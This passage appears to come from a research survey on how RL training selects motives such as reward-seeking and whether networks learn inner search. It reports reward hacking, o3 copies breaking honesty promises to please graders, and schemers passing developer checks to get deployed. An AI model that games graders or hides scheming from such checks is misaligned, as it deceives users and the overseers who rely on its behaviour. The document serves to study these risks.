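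These results make sense in terms of reward. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so following hints beats guessing only when the hints are more accurate than that. Doing the arithmetic earns even more, since the control models learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. A model that always follows hints that are right half the time earns only about half the available reward, yet one run ended with this behavior. Following hints may have been easier to find, after which the model had little practice at arithmetic. This would be a deceptive trap like the one in the T-maze.

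Following a good hint earns reward, whereas a fox's floppy ears merely accompanied tameness. Both fit the definition of hitchhiking because neither is part of the reward rule. Developers could remove the benefit of following hints by making the hints unreliable, but a purely incidental trait would need a different remedy because it would keep spreading for as long as it accompanied success.

The Price equation accounted closely for the change in sycophancy. To estimate $\omega$, the researchers sampled answers from the model before each update and calculated how likely the updated model was to write the same ones. Averaged over the three runs, the final estimates were within 0.016 of the measured changes. Since the equation is true by definition, this agreement shows that a moderate sample is enough to estimate its terms. The equation can't be used to forecast a training run, because the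 covariance has to be measured again at each step.

They also tracked 15 features in a model with two billion weights as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. To find the features, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. At the start of training, five of the 15 tended to be active in correct answers, five in wrong answers, and five in neither. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, although the model's answers kept improving after that. Estimates from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

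However, the researchers froze the part of the network where they measured these features. Each answer therefore activated the same features throughout training, which made the transmission term zero. The experiment shows that RL can make an internal feature more common by favouring the answers that activate it. It could not have detected a network starting to compute the same answers in a different way.

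### Several motives, one reward

The *behavioural selection model* applies similar reasoning to the computations that produce a model's answers. According to the forum post *Physics of RL*, the simplest form of this model is that a cognitive pattern becomes more common during training if it correlates with high reward. One such pattern might be a circuit that makes a robot grab any litter near the centre of its view. In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result.

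Suppose a coding agent trains on 100 tasks and gets one point of reward for each task where its program passes the tests. Five of the tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. An agent that only wants to write correct code scores 95, but agents with quite different motives could score 100. A reward-seeker wants the high score itself, while a schemer wants it as a way to gain power later. A third agent has no overall goal, only a collection of habits, one of which is to copy the expected output when a test looks faulty.

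The reward favours all three over the intended motive but cannot distinguish between them, because they belong to the same neutral set.

Developers' own checks can add another kind of selection, which could remove reward-seekers but leave schemers in place. For example, developers might credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could retrain or discard it, but a competent schemer might refuse in order to be deployed.

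The patchwork, like any set of fixed rules, may do badly on a new kind of task, while an agent that can work out what a new grader rewards may do well straight away. Varied training might therefore favour a reward-seeker.

### How variety could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. Each attempt at a task is either reward-seeking, meaning that the AI reasons about what will earn reward, or local, meaning that it uses skills specific to that environment. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, and let $R$ and $L$ be the success rates of reward-seeking and local attempts. A simplified version for one environment is

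$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)(R-L),$$

where $k$ sets the speed of learning. Reward-seeking spreads while the *skill gap*, $R - L$, is positive.

The gap changes as the AI practises. Each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it and to its *learnability*, the post's term for how quickly it improves with use. Reward-seeking can therefore win without an initial advantage if its success rate rises quickly enough. *Transfer* is how far learning in one environment carries over to others, including both skills and the habit of thinking about reward.

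Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, $R$ stays at 60%, and $k$ is 1. Nearly all the practice goes to local skill, so $L$ rises from 40% to 60% in eight units of time. The gap between $R$ and $L$ averages about ten percentage points during that time, which multiplies the odds of a reward-seeking attempt by about $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2. When $L$ reaches 60%, only about 2% of attempts are reward-seeking.

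Now suppose there are ten such environments, and the habit of thinking about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The habit grows ten times as fast, while each local skill improves at the same rate as before or more slowly. Over the same period, the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of about $e^8$, or 3,000, and its share of attempts reaches about 97%.

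In the post's simulations, a pattern that is rarer at the start needs more environments to take over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The trend held when environments differed in their starting skills and in how similar they were. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

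A commenter objects that the model ignores the resources a skill requires. Including them could favor reward-seeking, because one general skill might require fewer resources than many local ones. It could also count against reward-seeking, because knowing that a grader wants a working program does not tell an AI how to write one. If reward-seeking relies on local skill in every environment, the AI needs resources for both and might do better to put them all into local skill. The 2019 task-diversity model does include the resources needed to build a general method, and its outcome depends on how much is needed.

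Another comment points out that arithmetic also transfers between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training favours general patterns of every kind, which could include a habit of working out what the user wants. Where graders reward exactly what users want, that habit would earn as much reward as reward-seeking. The toy model doesn't include this alternative, so it gives a reason to expect general motives from varied training but no reason to expect a harmful one.

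In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a broader framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The selection term alone gives the size of a change but not its cause. They verified the framework on different models and RL setups. It predicts that if total computation stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Local skills would have to divide that computation between environments, as in the 2019 model, while a general habit could use all of it.

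### What happened to o3 and Olmo 3

A reward-seeker and an AI that wants what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in the other's the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader and not the users.

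The documents have to give the grader and another party opposing preferences, because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early test, the researchers trained a model to follow the preferences of OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favours a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whose preferences each of three specially trained models had learned to follow, at least on short programming tasks.

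The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one RL run, which did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader against users, developers or the law, though the strength of this trend varied from task to task. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed little over the run. This counts against the explanation that later copies simply responded more to anything in the documents.

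Another test involved a conflict between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest:

| Copy of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Differences between percentages shrink near 0% and 100% because rates cannot pass those limits, so Højmark and colleagues generally compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ for a rate $r$. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 in the early copy to 4.2 in the late one.

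As a side effect, both versions of the documents made promise-breaking much rarer in the early copy, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two versions' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The blogger vigji tried to replicate this effect on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published copies from before and after RL with rewards that a program can check. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reported no shift towards the grader. However, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that about three more weeks of this training roughly doubled how often a version of the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A model can evidently notice a test without siding with the grader.

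The o3 result is more detailed, and its controls make it likely that the model really changed during that run. The Olmo result suggests that RL does not always have this effect. The two models differ in too many ways, including their starting points and training tasks, to tell why the results differ. Neither experiment varied the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed, so neither tests the toy model's main prediction. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may be true of the most heavily trained models, but the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that RL generally makes models reward-seeking.

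### Wanting reward without searching for it

Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a grader whose approval it could seek. Conversely, an AI that refrains from cheating on a test only because it expects the grader would notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

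Like the test with the lever-pressing rat, Højmark and colleagues' method changes something that matters only if the behaviour depends on it. The o3 results are therefore good evidence that the late copy's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and so are evidence about its motives.

They are weaker evidence of inner search. A model could follow the rule "use whichever quotation marks the grader prefers" by recalling the preference and applying it, without comparing options. Breaking a promise when the grader rewards finished tasks could be a rule of the same kind. An inner optimizer would use its belief about the grader to evaluate possible actions. If that belief changed, a rule about quotation marks would change only the quotation marks, while a search could find ways to please the grader that no existing rule covered.

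The models' written reasoning is some further evidence. In tests for reward-seeking, the two copies of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of that reasoning weighs one action against another. But a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and what it writes doesn't always determine what it does, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge.

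The method also does not reveal why a model wants the grader's approval. A schemer that pursues approval to avoid retraining would give the same results as a model that values approval for its own sake. The motive could also be narrower than either. A comment on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work and would not tamper with its reward mechanism if it could. Such a model might side with the grader in coding tests but show little interest in reward elsewhere.

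### When the reward is indifferent

If two motives earn the same reward on average, the expected covariance between motive and reward is zero, but one motive can still become more common by chance. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, four with each motive, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. One motive will have more successes than the other 73% of the time, and the next update will tend to make that motive more common.

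Such errors would mostly cancel over many updates if nothing else changed. But a motive that becomes more common is also practiced more. In the toy model above, practice raises its success rate, so a motive that first gained ground by chance can come to succeed more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and examines how they depend on the model's state before RL.

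A mix of motives that arises by chance early in training can also become permanent. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, GRPO makes no update from them. So once a model succeeds at every training task with either motive, the reward stops changing the mix, which then persists unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

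The hint experiment shows how much can depend on chance. Runs with the same reward rule and hint accuracy ended with opposite behaviour, although the two outcomes earned different rewards. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found even more variety by letting a model with two billion weights rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and using the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, another produced a Party loyalist, and a third produced a model that declared its own drafts worth full marks. This is an extreme case because training the model also changes the rater, so an early quirk can alter later rewards. A fixed grader would prevent this.

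A motive also has to occur before training can reinforce it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives the reward is ever applied to. In a run of 12,800 attempts, a motive that appears in one attempt per hundred will occur about 128 times, while one that appears in one attempt per million has only about a 1.3% chance of occurring at all. As with the RNA shapes, a common motive can take over before a rarer one has appeared, even if the rarer one would have earned more reward.

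When motives earn equal reward, developers may therefore have more influence by shaping the model before RL than by changing the reward. Suppose an intended motive and reward-seeking would both succeed on every task. A grader that scores only results cannot reward the intended one more, but earlier training on suitable examples could make it the motive behind 99% of the first attempts instead of 50%. Reward-seeking would then take over only through a long run of luck or by transferring better between environments.

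## Does good performance require inner search, and where has it been found?

Selection on outputs would guarantee an inner optimizer if nothing else could pass the test. In the thousand-encodings example, the test would have to be hard enough to eliminate all 900 heuristic policies. Nobody has proved that a realistic test does this. The closest result is about *world models*, which predict what an agent's actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a world model.

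### How choices reveal a world model

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which can be a list of sub-goals to achieve in order. The length of the list is the goal's *depth*.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can press a red button to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 6, blue is the better bet and wins 65% of the time. If $k$ is 7, red is better and wins 62% of the time. A perfect agent switches from blue to red when $k$ reaches 7, so an observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Similar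 bets about every state, action and outcome reveal the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. Suppose that on every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in the recovered estimate $\hat P$ is then at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the lever, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 must encode the probability to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals of depth 10,001 must encode it to within about 0.02, so even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can achieve very long goals.

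The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment and does not choose at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the probabilities never change. The result does not hold for goals that concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent's choices on such goals put no useful limits on the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action has better odds.

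Success at a single long-term goal is not enough either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for maximizing one reward in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions contains $S\log_2 A$ bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

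Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment of that size. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents' models. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Later versions of the theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the theorem requires uniform competence, which imperfect agents cannot have on goals of unlimited depth. They prove this for agents that choose actions by a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal. Small errors can compound; for example, an agent with 99% of the best success rate at each step would have 37% of it after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

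They therefore prove a guarantee for one transition at a time, which requires the agent to be competent only on goals that depend on that transition. If the agent loses 5% on goals of depth up to 100, the original bound for the lever is 0.067 and theirs is 0.017. However, their certification procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check part of an agent's model against known facts but cannot discover unknown ones.

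*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. For random choices, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. The lever example shows why some such limit is necessary. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button, and then does its best, always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even if it knows nothing about the door.

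Average performance can also be enough, as Nayebi (2026) shows in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Suppose one side of a bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12-m$. An agent that picks the worse side with probability $w$ loses a fraction

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

of the best possible success rate. If the odds are 90 to 10, an agent that loses 5% picks the worse side less than 6% of the time. If they are 51 to 49, an agent that always picks the worse side loses only 4%. Competence therefore forces an agent to encode only the differences that matter for its tasks. For an agent with a partial view, these can include differences between past events, so it also needs memory.

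### A world model without a search

In this theorem, a system has a world model if someone could work out the probabilities from its choices. A table with 11 entries, one for each $k$ from 0 to 10, could store the right button for every bet about the lever. Someone could work out the 70% from this table, even though the table wouldn't predict or compare anything. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

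The theorem might still support inner search indirectly. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could cover them all, so an agent competent at all of them would have to compute its answers. Combining a world model with the current goal is a compact way to do that. But the proof uses far fewer goals. With 20 states, five actions and a depth of 100, it needs only about 200,000 bets, and a computer could easily store the right choice for each. The conditions that guarantee a world model therefore don't rule out a lookup table.

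The agent in the theorem also receives its goals from outside. An agent could be competent at every goal people give it without having an objective of its own, so we cannot infer from the theorem what a trained system would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

### One picture, two networks

A complete record of a system's outputs does not always show how the system works inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

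One network in each pair came from the website Picbreeder. Its users chose their favourites from 15 images, the site mutated the networks that had generated those favourites, and the users chose again. To make the other network, the researchers converted the evolved one into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved network's image.

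They then varied single weights. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the picture without changing the face in any recognizable way, and it almost always breaks the left-right symmetry.

A much smaller example shows how two networks with the same outputs can respond so differently. Both of these functions equal $|x|$ when every weight is 1:

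$$k\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_1\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+k_2\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Raising $k$ to 1.2 makes both sides of the V steeper, while raising $k_1$ to 1.2 changes only the right side. This is because the first network stores the symmetry once, while the second has two weights that happen to be equal.

The difference matters if training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks on part of their input, towards a variation of the original pattern and then back, and checked whether the rest of the pattern survived. When the variation suited the way the Picbreeder networks were organized, they forgot much less than gradient-trained networks that started with the same outputs. Further training can therefore affect two members of a neutral set differently, much as RNA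 sequences with the same shape can mutate into different new shapes.

The comparison between Picbreeder and gradient descent covers only three images (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the two methods differ in many ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, people chose the images, and nobody set a target in advance. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, whereas gradient descent had to match the finished picture from the start.

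The fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original networks. Gradient descent can also find well-organized solutions, although *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it does so only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.

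Varying one weight at a time might miss meaningful changes that need several weights to move together, so Kumar and colleagues also changed the skull networks' weights in random combinations. The contrast remained. None of these networks performs search, so they are only an analogy for the difference between a heuristic policy and an inner optimizer.

An agent's internals can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. After the mouse's policy had become optimal and nearly stopped changing, several measures of the network's complexity continued to fall, which a record of the mouse's moves alone would not have shown.

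### Can opening the network settle the question?

More than one explanation may fit what researchers find inside a network. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to test very many explanations. Different parts of the same network could each account for its behaviour, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm could also match the network's internal states.

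For example, suppose a network has to answer yes when exactly one of its inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. It computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),$$

and answers yes if $h_1-2h_2$ is above one half. On one explanation, the network counts the 1s and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. On another, $h_1$ records whether at least one input is 1, $h_2$ records whether both are, and the network answers yes if the first is true and the second is false.

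A common test copies an internal value from one run into another. If we copy $h_1=2$ from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where both are 0, the total becomes 2 and the network outputs yes. Both explanations predict this result, and they make the same predictions for every other swap of this kind, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

A search and a heuristic policy usually differ more than these two explanations do, especially in unfamiliar situations. To show that a network searches, researchers therefore need to show how it builds and revises plans and that its actions depend on those plans, not just that a probe finds information about the future.

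### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without building in a planner or a model of the game.

The network stores its working memory in 96 grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. It updates each channel by applying the same small set of weights at every square. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times.

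In 2025, Bush and colleagues found plans in such a network using *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. According to Du and Chung's summary in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), the network gradually refines its plans, and changing them changes what the agent does. Bush and colleagues also concluded from how the plans developed that the network searches both forwards and backwards.

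Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found 59 *path channels*, most of which stand for movement in a particular direction. A high value on one square of a "right" channel for boxes means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

Suppose a box has to move two squares down and then two squares right. The network first marks short stretches of path beside the box and the target. Its weights then extend these stretches square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

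Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the agent relies on these plans. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. They also rewrote the box channels to specify a different move, and the agent made that move 86% of the time.

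Extra thinking time also improves the results, which would not happen if the network followed a fixed list of moves. When researchers showed the network the starting position ten times before it had to act, its success rate rose by 4.7%. The network also often pauses without prompting, and its plan changes faster during these pauses.

The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it used the same mechanism to solve a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

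The Sokoban network compares options, because alternative paths compete and the strongest survives. It also represents part of an objective, since it marks the target squares and builds paths back from them. But the aim of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the weights that start and extend the paths. In a route planner, by contrast, a user can change the destination without changing the search procedure. Whether the Sokoban network meets the 2019 definition of an inner optimizer depends on how explicit its objective has to be. It is a much better candidate than the evolved lever-pressing networks, which only strengthened successful responses.

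Both the architecture and the task favoured planning. The network reuses its weights at every square and every step, so a few weights that extend a path by one square can build a path of any length. Search therefore needs fewer precisely set weights than a long list of rules. Sokoban also has a huge variety of levels, and its mistakes can be irreversible, so it helps to plan before acting.

Du and Chung's study gives an idea of how hard it is to identify such a mechanism. They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues, but not the answers. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings. They were better at locating information about future moves than at explaining how the network used it. They did not discover that the network plans in both directions.

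### Looking ahead in chess

A network can also look ahead without repeating its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer that processes each position in a single pass. Leela normally combines it with a separate tree search, but the researchers examined it alone.

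"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that the choice of move by Leela Chess Zero's policy network depended strongly on what the network had stored about squares that would matter only later. Some of its attention heads carried information from the destination square of a future move back to that of the move it was about to make. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

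These results show that the network uses information about future moves, but not that it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up by Diogo Cruz, reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and uses information up to seven moves ahead. Neither study isolates an internal objective, such as checkmate, that the network uses to score those lines.

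The training method helps explain the look-ahead. Leela trains this network to predict the moves its tree search favors, so reproducing the results of a search lowers the network's loss. Looking ahead also improves play in chess, because a move that loses a piece may be best if it forces checkmate two turns later.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some transformers seem to optimize a prediction rather than a plan. Von Oswald and colleagues argued this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), starting from a similarity between one step of gradient descent and the calculation in a simplified attention layer.

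Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $wx$, starts with $w=0$, and tries to lower the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(y_i-wx_i)^2$ on a few examples. After one step of size $\eta$, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

The attention layer also adds up one contribution from each example, weighted by how well that example matches the new input. If the contribution is $\eta y_i$ and the match is $x_i x$, the layer computes the same prediction. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems, the layers came to behave almost exactly like this construction.

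Additional layers can take further steps. If the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the step size is 0.1, the predictions for an input of 3 after one, two and three steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the right answer of 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues called these networks mesa-optimizers, but the networks fall short of the 2019 definition. They improve an estimate according to a criterion without comparing options. Each layer adjusts a single estimate by a formula, and no layer needs to calculate the total error. The objective is only implicit in the form of the adjustment.

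Later in 2023, Shen and colleagues questioned whether the account applies to ordinary language models. They argued that it depends on unrealistic assumptions, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. Fu and colleagues found that even on linear regression, the predictions of deeper transformers improve from layer to layer more like those of Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Both methods end up with nearly the same predictions, so researchers had to compare the intermediate layers to see which method the transformers resembled.

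Both the architecture and the task favour this solution. Attention already computes sums of the required form, and because every input contains a new regression problem, the network cannot rely on one stored answer.

### Learning to search a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) gives a proof about a more familiar kind of search, in which a transformer has to find a path through a network of one-way links. The prompt lists the links, the starting point and the target, and the transformer writes down each point it visits. To succeed, it has to choose between branches, keep track of where it has been, and turn back at dead ends.

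Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads only to D, C leads to E, and the target is E. A *depth-first search* might write A, B, D, B, A, C, E. It follows the first branch to its end, returns to A, and tries the other.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer to do this, and that the transformer then succeeds on graphs it has not seen. They also prove that the size of a one-layer transformer, measured as the number of attention heads times their width and numerical precision, must grow with the square of the number of points. With two layers, a size that grows only slightly faster than the number of points is enough.

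Extra layers allow the transformer to look ahead before it chooses a branch. For $k \ge 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a horizon of

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 129 for ten. The horizon grows so quickly because each layer can combine what earlier ones have found. If the transformer has recorded which points lie within four steps of each point, joining those records shows which lie within eight. In the small example, a horizon of two steps is enough to see from A that C leads to the target, so the transformer can write A, C, E.

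The proof about training covers only the two-layer transformer. Ma and Sojoudi chose by hand the weights that produce the longer horizons, so it is still unknown whether gradient descent would find those weights.

The two-layer transformer tries alternatives and has an explicit target, which the prompt supplies. It takes a branch it has not yet explored, without ranking the alternatives. Its training examples were records of depth-first searches, so it learned to imitate a search procedure that people had already chosen. The Sokoban network is better evidence that search can arise without demonstrations, because its training rewarded only results in the game.

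## Where does the analogy between evolution and training break down?

Humans plan and compare options against goals, so evolution has produced at least one kind of inner optimizer. This looks like a precedent for neural networks because gradient descent also builds on whatever scores well. But the two processes differ, and some of the differences make an inner optimizer more likely in neural networks while others make it less likely.

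### Blind mutation and downhill gradients

Mutation changes a genome at random, while gradient descent calculates a direction that lowers the loss. A small random step in a network's weights is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, and in a network with $n$ weights it typically changes the loss about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a gradient step of the same length. With 167,000 weights, that ratio is about 1/400.

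If mutations are small, their randomness mostly just makes the search slower. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that when small random mutations to a network are kept or rejected according to their effect on the loss, the network follows gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many runs, the two methods are equivalent.

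Larger mutations change what the search finds. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied an evolution strategy (ES), which makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the weights in the direction of the better ones. This looks like a rough way to measure the slope of the score. But the method actually raises the average score of the whole cloud of copies,

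$$J(\theta) = E[f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)],$$

where $\theta$ is the centre of the cloud, $f$ is the score, $\epsilon$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.

Suppose an inner optimizer scores 1 but needs ten weights set to within about 0.1, while a heuristic policy scores 0.8 and needs its ten weights set only to within about 1. If the score falls off as a bell curve of width $s$ in each weight, a cloud centred on a peak of height $h$ has an average score of

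$$h\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{5}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the averages are 0.95 for the inner optimizer and 0.80 for the heuristic policy. With $\sigma = 0.2$, they are 0.0003 and 0.66. Large mutations therefore rule out the better system because it is fragile.

Lehman and colleagues showed such effects in simple landscapes with two adjustable numbers. In a ring-shaped landscape, a wide cloud centred on the hole, where the reward was zero, because many of its copies landed on the ring. In another landscape, a strip of zero reward separated the starting area from a better one. A wide cloud crossed the strip because some copies landed on the far side, while a method that followed the local slope stopped at the edge. When there was nothing better on the far side, the wide cloud stayed put.

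The same preference for robustness appeared in networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. All the networks walked about equally well. After random changes of the size that evolution strategies (ES) had used in training, the ES networks kept significantly more of their score than networks trained by a gradient-based method or by a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. The genetic algorithm had worked only with mutations about nine times smaller than those changes.

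*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the ES estimate approaches an estimate calculated from differences in score as the number of copies grows. This is compatible with the humanoid result, because the differences in the proof are taken across the same cloud of copies, however wide it is.

Gradient descent can therefore preserve a delicate search mechanism that large mutations would destroy, and it can adjust all the parts at once. But it gets no guidance where a half-built mechanism doesn't help, so whether gradients make inner optimizers more likely depends on how useful the intermediate stages are. In the Sokoban network, even a short stretch of planned path probably helps, so gradient descent may have been able to build search gradually.

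### One network instead of a population

Training a single network is less likely to produce a rare inner optimizer than evolving a population is, even if that optimizer would outperform every heuristic policy. Suppose one starting point in 100 leads to such an optimizer. A single training run would find it 1% of the time, and a developer who trains 20 networks and keeps the best would have about an 18% chance of finding it. An evolving population with 1,000 different starting points would contain about ten lineages that lead to one, and their descendants could take over. Pope notes that one big training run produces more capability than many small ones for the same computation. Developers therefore have little reason to train a population of large models.

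A large network has room for a half-built mechanism beside rules that already work, much as a genome has room for a spare copy of a gene. But gradient descent improves the mechanism only if doing so lowers the loss, and when the rules work well, there is little loss left to reduce.

### What survives a lifetime

An animal's genes do not record what it has learned. Evolution can use experience within a lifetime only by building a brain that learns, and each new brain has to start again. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, after which natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Gradient descent updates the weights directly from each batch of data, so it already does what evolution needed an inner learner to do.

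*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading and disputes the claim that whatever animals learn disappears when they die. Some birds, for instance, learn songs from their elders, although no bird inherits a brain that is already trained.

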